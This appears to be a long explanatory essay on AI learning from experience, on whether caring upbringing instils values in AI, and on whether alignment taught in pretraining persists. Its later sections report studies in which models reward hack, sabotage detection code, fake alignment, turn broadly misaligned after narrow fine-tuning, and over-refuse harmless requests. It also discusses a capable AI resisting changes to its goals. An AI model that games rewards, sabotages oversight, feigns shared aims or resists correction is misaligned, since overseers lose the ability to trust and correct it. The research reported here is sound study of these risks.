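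Such software is meant to speed up learning. According to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, infants' early expectations about objects help them learn faster, because physics works the same way even when the task is new. But the Frostbite gap is now weaker evidence that machines need this software. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero, which had no built-in idea of an object, beat the human reference score on the median Atari game after two hours of play on each. It did so partly by learning a model of each game and planning with it.

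Marcus made a related point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by self-play and became a favourite example of starting from nothing. It actually began with the rules of the game and a built-in method of searching ahead. Sutton would presumably reply that he recommends building in search, but the rules still matter, because most situations in life don't come with a full set of rules.

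The strongest argument for innateness comes from animals. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, observes that a zebra can walk soon after birth, which it can't have learned by trial and error. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) records his view that animals have an "outer loop of evolution" that AI systems lack. Much of the learning took place over millions of generations before the animal was born.

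The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about what evolution hands down. According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he argued that about 3 gigabytes of DNA must contain something closer to a method of learning than to knowledge. A rough count supports part of this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most

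3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits.

Patel's figure allows a full byte for each letter of the genome, though two bits are enough. An adult brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, so the genome has far less than a thousandth of a bit for each. It can't list the connections and has to supply rules for growing them. But short rules can produce very specific abilities, as the zebra shows. The genome's 6 billion bits are also six times what Turing thought the whole imitation game would need, though most of the genome surely has nothing to do with thinking.

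Evolution also gives evidence for both sides of the argument with Sutton. It is a very large search that nobody guided with theories of the mind, so its success supports his case for general methods. But it produces newborns that already have a lot of structure, and a builder who can't rerun evolution needs another source for that structure. Karpathy says pretraining, which he calls "our crappy evolution", supplies it.

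### The era of experience

Sutton made a further argument against bulk training with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems have used, or soon will have used, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from such data is nearing a limit in mathematics, coding and science. They add that new theorems and inventions lie beyond existing human data. Data that an agent generates through its own actions doesn't run out in this way, because it gets richer as the agent improves.

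Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also illustrates how hard it is to do without the human proofs.

They want agents to live in one long stream of experience, to act on the world as well as converse, and to earn *grounded rewards*, which come from the results of their actions. If an agent invents a cake recipe, an expert in ordinary training may judge it just by reading it, whereas a grounded reward comes from somebody who has eaten the cake. Relying on the expert's judgement limits the agent, because it can't learn that a recipe is better than the expert thinks.

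Silver and Sutton don't ask for an infancy, a staged syllabus or a parent, although a stream of this kind sounds like a childhood. They do leave room for a teacher, remarking in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience. By that standard, the corrections a student model gets from its teacher are also experience.

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel. According to Patel's summary on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* page, Sutton thinks language models can't learn on the job, however large they get. He thinks an agent with the right design would need no special training phase and would learn as it went along, as all animals do. Patel's headline was that Sutton considers language models a dead end.

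This disagreement is partly about what counts as learning from experience. Silver and Sutton's own definition includes adapting to feedback within a conversation without any change to the weights, which language models can do. But the models generally can't retain what they learn this way. A new employee knows the office after a few weeks of work, while a model whose weights stay fixed after release starts the next conversation with whatever notes its developers have saved for it.

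### Animals, ghosts and stone soup

Karpathy replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He found it amusing that language-model researchers treat *The Bitter Lesson* as almost biblical while its author doesn't think their models follow it. He conceded much of the criticism. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he admitted that today's models have no single clean algorithm one could turn loose on the world, because people shape them at every stage, from choosing the text to designing the rewards.

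But he rejected both of the usual proofs that a purer method would work, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules and animals start with what evolution gave them. He thinks a language model is more like a ghost made from human documents, and that it may be useful without becoming like an animal. This is a sensible position for an engineer, but it means giving up the claim that the method resembles a child's upbringing, and it leaves open how capable such models can become.

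Patel later took a middle position. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a mistake either. He also described imitation as a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He expects language models to reach human-level intelligence first and then build the kind of successors Sutton wants.

In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, which she had used before, travellers promise a village a soup made from nothing but a stone, then persuade each villager to add a carrot or an onion. In her version the stone is the algorithm, and the soup is good because of the villagers, the millions of people who wrote the text and rated the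 answers.

Gopnik's story makes much the same criticism of hidden human work as Brooks did. It also brings her surprisingly close to Sutton's objection to building in what people have discovered, because a network trained on other people's sentences contains those discoveries. They disagree about what to do next. Gopnik has long stressed that children explore under the protection of adults, who feed them and pass on a culture, whereas Sutton's agents mostly have the world and a reward. She co-authored the Crafter study, which linked children's progress to variety and control, and a reward for finishing a game gives no information about either until the end.

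### Betting on experience in 2026

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's reported first funding at around a billion dollars, which would be the largest first round for a European start-up. Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* page, they call *synthetic data* (training data that a program generates) "a big mistake", and Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction.

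That hypothesis directly challenges XLand and worlds made from video, where the agent can learn only what the simulator contains. It also strengthens Sutton's case against built-in physics, since no list of rules would be complete. But the money investors have put up shows only what they hope for.

The results of 2026 have changed how plausible some of these positions look, but they haven't settled much between them. Language models have kept improving quickly, which makes "dead end" look premature. Much of that improvement has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which is experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, but these models still begin with an enormous amount of human text. Karpathy's account, pretraining followed by practice, describes current systems better than Sutton's does.

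The year's results were mostly discouraging for hand-made schedules, since a plain mixture of easy and hard logic problems worked better than ordering them easiest first or hardest first. The most interesting result on innate knowledge came from Michael Frank's group at Stanford, whose new kind of model reportedly learned more about how objects move from infants' head-camera footage. If other groups confirm this, V-JEPA failed on a child's footage because of the way it learned, not because of the footage or a lack of inborn physics.

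Oak Lab has an unusually specific target, a network with a trillion weights that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units, but his group's 2023 tests didn't measure forgetting. A convincing demonstration would be to train one network on a single stream of data for months, without storing and replaying past data, and then test it on what it learned in the first week.

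## Would an AI brought up with care come to share its carers' values?

A network that kept learning for months, as Oak Lab intends, would pick up habits of conduct as well as skills. Some researchers hope a good upbringing would make those habits good. Children mostly learn to be honest and fair because adults look after them, set an example and trust them with more as they grow. A machine that learns from experience might become decent in the same way, without anyone having to define decency first.

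### The case for a good upbringing

Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, has made this case in the most detail. In an early essay, he proposed instilling values partly by programming and partly by teaching through experience. In 2008 he and Stephan Bugaj set out stages of ethical development for machines, adapted from psychologists' theories about children. At the first, pre-ethical stage, a machine shows empathy only erratically. At the conventional stage, it understands rules and fairness, and feels most for those who resemble it. At the mature stage, it has made its principles consistent and uses reason to extend its empathy to unfamiliar people and situations.

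Goertzel and Bugaj thought a machine would move through these stages by combining simulation, which lets it imagine what another person is going through, with reasoning from uncertain evidence. A teacher therefore has to suit the lesson to the stage, since a machine that can't yet imagine being cheated would learn little from a lecture on justice. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel want a machine to encounter its principles in its own experience as well as in instructions. By that standard, a teacher who recommends honesty while deceiving the machine is teaching it to deceive.

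Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly machine, and staged ethical teaching is only one of their nine measures. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel describes Richard Loosemore's stronger claim that a machine which learned certain values from its teachers, and acts on them in many settings, probably holds them in every setting. In 2016 Goertzel proposed a version that applies only if the teaching is consistent and takes place in real dealings with people, and if the machine has little computing power left over after doing what its teachers ask. With plenty left over, it might be able to pretend to hold the values.

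Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses some of these ideas. In January 2026 it published a long document on the character it wants Claude to have, in which it explains the reasons for its instructions and promises Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing, has compared the task to explaining things to a brilliant six-year-old, who would see through anything dishonest.

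### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known objection in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). He retells a television story in which a captain takes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and fits it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks parents' kindness is like that lever, because it works on a child only through a brain that evolution built to respond to it. People overlook the brain because all children have one, while their upbringings differ.

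Yudkowsky argues by analogy with an animal that grows a fur coat when the weather turns cold. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has fur, because it also has to sense the cold and connect that signal to hair growth. By the same reasoning, a machine that becomes kind if its parents are kind is harder to design than one that is kind however it is raised, so anyone who can't build the simpler machine can't build the one that depends on its upbringing. He argues that a program whose only goal is paperclips would still have that goal after a loving childhood.

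Children also do more than copy their surroundings. Those who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a full language with a grammar that the adults' speech lacked. Yudkowsky adds that Soviet schooling and posters failed to produce selfless workers, because no childhood environment triggers that response in humans.

*Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group post, summarises two methods resembling an upbringing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *associative value accretion*, the machine starts with some machinery for forming new values as it deals with the world, as people seem to do. Programmers would have to build that machinery, and Bostrom expected the human version to be hard to copy. In *motivational scaffolding*, programmers give the young machine simple temporary goals and replace them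 with the real ones once it can understand those.

Scaffolding, which gives a machine a temporary goal and later replaces it, is hard to time. A young machine can't yet represent a value such as fairness, and a very capable one may resist the change. If its temporary goal is to win at chess, it judges every plan by how many games it would win, and letting programmers give it a different goal would mean fewer wins. Children don't generally fight to keep the goals they had at four. Bostrom explains this partly by saying that people don't pursue fixed goals so single-mindedly, and a participant in the reading group reasonably asked why a machine must be different.

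### What the objection takes for granted

Yudkowsky had in mind a machine whose goals programmers write by hand. Upbringing can't change the paperclip program because its maker fixed its goals. Yudkowsky asks whether programmers would really write, line by line, code that makes a machine resent them for treating it badly. Nobody has to write such code for a neural network, which acquires its responses during training. A developer can produce a conditional response, such as answering in French when the user writes in French, by supplying examples, without understanding how the network does it. The fur-coat argument is therefore much weaker for neural networks.

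His objection still holds if the human response to care depends on mechanisms that evolved for that purpose, and if a general learner would not acquire an equivalent. Research on infants and twins is relevant to the first condition.

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies of 6 and 10 months a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. One character pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 26 of 28 babies reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that judging others by their actions is probably a biological adaptation. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, Hamlin (2013) argued for an innate moral core, partly on the grounds that babies have had so little chance to learn morality. But a six-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about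 1,800 hours of experience, much of it with somebody helping.

A much larger study did not reproduce the result. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants. Of the roughly 300 infants in the main condition, 49 per cent chose the helper. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six points, so this version of the experiment produces no strong preference.

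The wider literature is less clear. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants, including work with other kinds of scene, and found that 64 per cent preferred the character who behaved well. Its statistical checks found no publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, which is often a sign of it. Results also depended on whether infants saw live shows or films, and Lucca's team used films. FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2026 attempt to replicate a different helper test. In it, 58 per cent of 24 Norwegian infants and 57 per cent of 30 Javanese infants preferred the helper. The catalogue counts this as a failure because neither figure differs reliably from 50 per cent, but the groups were so small that neither differs reliably from 64 per cent either.

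A solid preference for helpers would show whom babies like, but not how the babies themselves will behave. The ability to recognise care is more relevant. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* reports that infants can work out which characters care about each other from who helps whom. A child probably needs some such ability before kindness can affect it. It is unknown whether infants are born with this ability or learn it in their first months, and the weak results on helpers don't rule out an inborn mechanism that matures later.

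### Twins

If loving homes made people good, children from the same home should resemble each other in character more than their genes explain. Twin studies estimate this. Let a be the share of the differences between people that is due to genes, and c the share due to the home that twins have in common. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so the expected correlations are

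r_identical = a + c
r_fraternal = a/2 + c

and therefore c = 2 × r_fraternal − r_identical. For personality, typical correlations are around 0.5 and 0.25, which makes c about zero. The method assumes that families don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter.

Home life accounts for a somewhat larger share of the differences in moral behaviour. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour. They attributed 16 per cent of the differences to shared environment, 41 per cent to genes and 43 per cent to experiences that siblings don't share, a figure that also includes measurement error. In 2006 Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin studied parents' ratings of how kind and helpful their twins were, and estimated that the shared home explained 47 per cent of the differences at age two and 3 per cent at seven.

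These figures count against the idea that an especially loving home reliably produces an especially good adult. But they mostly compare ordinary homes within one society. A twin study in England would also find that the home has almost no effect on which language people speak, because nearly all the twins speak English, yet children learn their language entirely from the people around them. Conditions far outside the ordinary range do affect children. Those whom British families adopted from Romanian orphanages after more than six months of severe neglect had higher rates of social difficulties, which often lasted into adulthood. The findings therefore fit both Yudkowsky's account, in which inborn machinery needs only a tolerable environment, and one in which children learn decency from their whole culture and parents add little to what everyone around them already teaches.

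### Less machinery, or machinery that someone builds

One reply to Yudkowsky is that the inborn machinery behind human values is simpler than he supposes. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory*, which holds that human values form from a person's history of rewards, with little inborn content. They assume that most of the brain starts out roughly random and learns by prediction and reinforcement. When a baby happens to drink some juice, a simple inborn circuit responds to the sugar with a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the drink. At first the baby learns only to grab juice when it is in view. As the child learns more about the world, the same tendency starts to influence its plans, such as going to the kitchen. Pope and Turner call each such tendency a *shard*, and think adult values are made of many shards that compete and bargain.

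Turner also argues that genes can specify only simple triggers, such as sweetness. They can't directly specify a value like "my mother's happiness", because the place where that concept will form in the brain isn't fixed in advance. If Turner is right, a developer might produce good values with simple rewards and the right sequence of experiences.

Shard theory assumes less innate machinery behind human values, but it still assumes some. A baby that found nothing rewarding in a smile or a warm touch would not learn to value people through them. A machine has no such reward circuits unless its developer supplies them, and a kind word to an agent in training does not affect its reward unless somebody has connected the two.

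The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a good upbringing depends on inborn drives for its effect, and he proposes to give machines such drives. He accepts that most of the brain learns from scratch, but thinks that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an elaborate set of inborn drives, including the roots of compassion, guilt and the wish for approval. He would work out how these drives operate and build something similar into a machine's reward, after which a good upbringing could have some effect.

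Bill Hibbard suggested a similar plan in 2001. He wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and posture, and then to have that recognition wired in as their basic emotion. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, since these could satisfy the recogniser better than happy people do. Byrnes has a similar problem, because his reward would have to respond to what another person feels, and the machine's notion of feelings forms inside a network that nobody fully understands. In 2024 he published a sketch of how the brain might manage this, but it remains a hypothesis. Human drives also include envy and spite, and nobody knows whether the rest would still work if a designer tried to leave those out.

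### A child that has read everything

Language models start from a position that neither side had in mind in 2008. Yudkowsky complained that a program containing the line "apple is-a fruit" has the word but none of the knowledge that makes it useful to a person. A pretrained model has learned from enormous numbers of sentences about apples, promises, cruelty and gratitude. The computer scientist Ernest Davis anticipated part of this in a response to Bostrom, reprinted in *Superintelligence 20*. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people must understand what they consider moral, and that it is then hard to see why making it follow that morality should be difficult. He suggested choosing a list of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of.

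Present models can make a reasonable attempt at that instruction, which partly vindicates Davis. But understanding morality does not ensure acting on it, as confidence tricksters show. Learning to predict text teaches a model to continue a cruel character's speech as well as a kind one's. Later training therefore has to favour the kind character, which is still easier than creating kindness in a blank machine.

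Pretraining may make an AI respond to care in some of the ways a child does. Human writing is full of people who respond to love with loyalty and to contempt with anger, and a network that predicts such writing learns those patterns without any evolved drives. It also learns unwelcome patterns. Yudkowsky thought that nobody would bother to program a sullen teenager, but a model trained on enough novels can portray one. How long such patterns last under further training is a separate question. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mostly from their own experience. Those agents would begin with fewer human concepts, so Yudkowsky's objection applies more strongly to them.

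### Which parts can be tested now

Loving parents usually also set a good example, so the effects of care and example are hard to separate in a family. A researcher could separate them easily in a language model by fine-tuning two copies on conversations in which the model's replies were identical but users were warm to one copy and contemptuous to the other. Developers usually calculate the training error only on the model's replies, so both copies would practise the same behaviour. If they later behaved the same with new users, the way people treated them would have made no difference, and any benefit of a caring upbringing would have to come from the examples. If they differed, the researcher could test each copy with both kind and rude users to see whether it had acquired a settled character or a habit of treating users as they treated it.

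Because models can be copied exactly, they also allow better twin studies than human twins do. A researcher could give a hundred identical models different upbringings, then give models of several designs the same upbringing, and compare how much upbringing and design affect their conduct. If Yudkowsky's objection is right, design will matter a great deal. To test the role of human writing, the researcher would need another group of models pretrained on text without descriptions of families and childhood. This would be expensive, and filters would miss some of the descriptions. Byrnes's idea could be tested with simulated agents, only some of which receive a reward for another agent's success. They would all grow up among the same helpful companions and then meet new ones.

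Researchers can also partly test Goertzel's condition about spare computing power by varying how much a model can reason before it acts and checking whether its conduct changes. Loosemore's claim that taught values extend to every setting is harder to test, because the most important setting is one where the machine is too powerful for anyone to correct, and researchers can't safely create it. They can simulate it, but a capable model may recognise the simulation.

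## Do values taught early in training hold better than values added later?

Developers of language models usually train a model's conduct last, in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Children, by contrast, are usually taught about honesty before they have read much.

There are three reasons to suspect that behavior taught in fine-tuning is shallow. First, fine-tuning can involve far less training than pretraining: the models in Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Pretraining*, were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion in the first stage of fine-tuning. Second, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes a network's later layers and leaves its basic representations alone. Third, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During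 Pretraining?*, cite work which found that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a reply, so a model tricked into starting a harmful answer may well finish it.

### A pull towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the tendency to drift back towards pretraining *elasticity*. Its theory treats a model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a smaller file. If a model has learned from two bodies of text, the theory predicts that further training will do more damage to what it learned from the smaller one, roughly in inverse proportion to size. With 140 times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, nearly all the damage would fall on the fine-tuned behaviour.

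To test this, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier ones'. For every model and dataset, training error was lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier copy's answers. They also trained models on good examples and then on bad ones. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster.

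The faster deterioration is weak evidence by itself, because a model that behaves better has more room to get worse. A pull towards pretraining is also hard to distinguish from ordinary forgetting. The drift doesn't always happen, either. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on about 730 million more tokens of programming exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the models' answers to questions about AI conduct hardly changed.

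### One bad lesson

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly far outside that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers whose code contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* when its behavior goes against what people intended.

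*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversation presented the insecure code as educational. So the harm came from what the code implied about its writer. In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed an explanation called the *persona selection model*, in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer and fine-tuning picks one of them. Under this model, code with hidden security flaws is evidence for a careless or malicious writer, who would also give bad advice on other subjects.

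### Moving the lessons earlier

If late training changes a model only shallowly, one remedy is to teach good conduct during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with about 100 million weights. In the best of its five methods, a program scored each passage and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trained on both kinds of passage, and the researchers later had it generate text starting from the "good" marker. This cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten and worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback. But the fine-tuned models received feedback only in the last half or last tenth of training, so they got less of it as well as getting it later.

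*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's later account, mentions two exceptions. Another method resisted hostile prompts about toxicity better, and filtering out bad text gave better results on a programming test. The fine-tuning in the 2023 work measured how well the models learned other tasks, not whether their good conduct lasted.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, came closer to an upbringing. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages, sometimes as a conversation between a parent and a child of middle-school age. The parent keeps the original ideas, explains why they are sensitive, and tells the child to understand them without copying them. The researchers also turned the worst pages into requests followed by refusals, and inserted a warning marker into harmful text. On standard safety tests, a model with 1.7 billion weights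 complied with 8.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for a model trained without these lessons. Much of the advantage remained after fine-tuning on harmless data.

That comparison is between early lessons and none, so it doesn't show whether timing matters. The model may also have learned to refuse too readily, since it turned down 33 per cent of harmless requests when another team tested it.

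### What the text says about AI

Tice and colleagues changed how the pretraining text portrayed AI systems. They generated millions of documents, including news articles, lectures and plot summaries, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation does the right thing, with an explanation of why it avoided the alternative. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They tested models with 6.9 billion weights by asking them to choose between two actions, one always misaligned, in situations such as designing a successor.

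Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9 per cent of the time. On 1,503 questions about situations the researchers had left out of the documents, the rate fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent. Filtering discussion of AI out of the training text lowered the rate only to 31 per cent on the main set of questions. The team also tried stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These had much less effect than documents written for the purpose, perhaps because most of a story is plot and scenery.

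They also varied when the good examples came:

| When the good examples came | Tokens of good examples | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning (%) | Misaligned choices after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45 | 35 |
| Throughout pretraining | 5.5 billion | 9 | 13 |
| In the last 9 per cent | 0.5 billion | 6 | 24 |
| In the last 1 per cent | 0.5 billion | 1 | 15 |

The late examples had the strongest immediate effect, with a small fraction of the text, but that effect also faded more. After the same fine-tuning, the early learner lost 4 points and the late learners lost 18 and 14. Early teaching may explain the smaller loss, but the early learner also had eleven times as many examples, and the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of the number of examples.

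Good examples in pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment either. The team fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data. If emergent misalignment were just a return to behavior learned in pretraining, better pretraining data should have helped.

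### The same lessons, sooner or later

Sam and colleagues tested timing with lessons like those in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the lessons at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Before the lessons began, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics the 20 per cent model did best. Starting at the beginning was better only when the generation method dropped any continuation likely to lead to the warning marker.

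Models that started earlier again received more lessons. The researchers argue that timing must matter too, because more lessons did not consistently make a model safer. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show how large either effect is. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites this study and *Safety Pretraining* as showing that behaviour acquired in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour added later, but the results are more mixed than that.

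The cleanest comparison comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted a note into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, some harmful and some harmless. In each note, a future assistant comments in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a written list of principles. The notes averaged 53 tokens and added about half a per cent to the text. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the notes throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on the same notes in the last stage. Both then had the same fine-tuning.

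The early learner chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 points less often than the late learner, and scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the principles. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among sixteen values, while the late learner, like a model without notes, ranked learning and creativity highest. With smaller models and less text, these gaps were only about 4 and 7 points. Late notes helped a model resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers, at least as well as early ones did.

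Since the dose was equal, this is the best evidence so far that timing matters for values. One possible confound, though, is that the training steps shrink during the last stage, the cooldown, so the same note may have moved the late learner's weights less. Tice's team raised the step size again before its own late stage, which may help explain why late examples worked so well there. Minder and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at this size.

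The early advantage survived some later training. After 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, every model's values got worse, but the early learners kept their lead. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all of the models, from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Replaying 3,000 safety examples alongside the chemistry restored most of what the models had lost. The values also needed the right fine-tuning to appear. When the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary answers, which didn't sound like the assistant in the notes, the early learner's advantage in the dilemmas largely disappeared.

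In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) suggest why order might matter. They trained tiny networks on two conflicting tasks, copying the first symbol of a string or copying the last. All 100 networks learned both tasks when one dominated at first and the mixture gradually became even, but only 22 did when the mixture was even from the start. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task. Those first trained on an uneven mixture rarely refused the other task by mistake, because they used partly separate internal pathways for the two tasks, while the rest used the same pathway for both.

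The dominant task got about 70 per cent of the examples overall, so dose differed here as well. But refusals were cleaner whichever task the researchers suppressed, which a difference in dose doesn't easily explain. Copying symbols is very different from having values, though a second experiment, with an artificial language, also found that rules held better when early training emphasised sentences that obeyed them.

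### When reinforcement learning follows

Commercial models go through harsher training than chemistry lessons. Reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model may get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how this affects a model's behavior. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the tests register as passed. Then they trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, chosen because the cheats worked on them.

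When the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Ordinary safety training afterwards made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

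The best remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, fits the persona explanation, because cheating with permission is not evidence of bad character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate test. Misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. The researchers also fine-tuned a model in advance on documents stating that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model came to affirm this, even in debate and under hostile prompting, but the belief did not protect it as prompts with the same message did. Teaching values mainly through documents is therefore risky, because a model can firmly defend a principle that does not guide its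 conduct.

A simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) isolates the effect of later rewards on rules learned earlier. Simple learners first picked up rules of conduct from people, then moved to a world that rewarded only finished tasks. Without replay of the earlier lessons, their chance of breaking a rule rose from under 1 per cent to over 99 within five encounters with each situation. With full replay, one kind of network kept the rules almost perfectly, while another broke them about 12 per cent of the time in some situations.

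None of the early-teaching experiments described here included long reinforcement learning afterward. Tice's and Minder's teams both call its effects an open question. The gap is serious because some laboratories now use about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Minder and colleagues cite a 2026 post from OpenAI's alignment researchers as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode alignment.

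### Teaching the reasons

Laboratories have meanwhile changed what they teach. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its judgements serve as the reward in further training. In 2024 Anthropic described a similar process, *character training*, for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

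By 2026 Anthropic was putting more weight on reasons. In its January document on Claude's character, the company prefers judgement to rigid rules in most cases, partly because a narrow rule can teach the wrong general lesson. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. This worry resembles emergent misalignment, but the cause would be a well-meant rule rather than insecure code. Since 2024 OpenAI has trained reasoning models to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before answering. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, examines how teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour affects it.

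Independent evidence on the effect of giving reasons is thin and somewhat mixed. In Minder's smaller models, adding reasons for refusing to the notes improved choices in the dilemmas, but it lowered scores on the principles and weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Models with third-person notes, or with plain summaries of the documents, scored about as poorly on the principles as a model with no notes. One encouraging result suggests that early principles carry over. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle, the model that had learned the principles early still cited it about a fifth as often as usual, while the model without notes never did.

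### If the early values are wrong

A method that makes good values last would presumably make bad ones last too, just as careless rewards made bad habits last in Turing's P-type machine. Critical periods are a reason to take this danger seriously in modern networks. Correcting a pretraining mistake is also expensive if the developer has to start again. Each of Tice's models cost roughly $35,000 to train from start to finish, and a leading commercial model costs far more.

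Minder's results give this fear some support. The researchers found the internal signal that a model uses for refusing and deleted it. Refusals fell sharply in every model, but the models taught values early kept their lead in values. If the list of principles had been bad, the same persistence would have been at least a nuisance.

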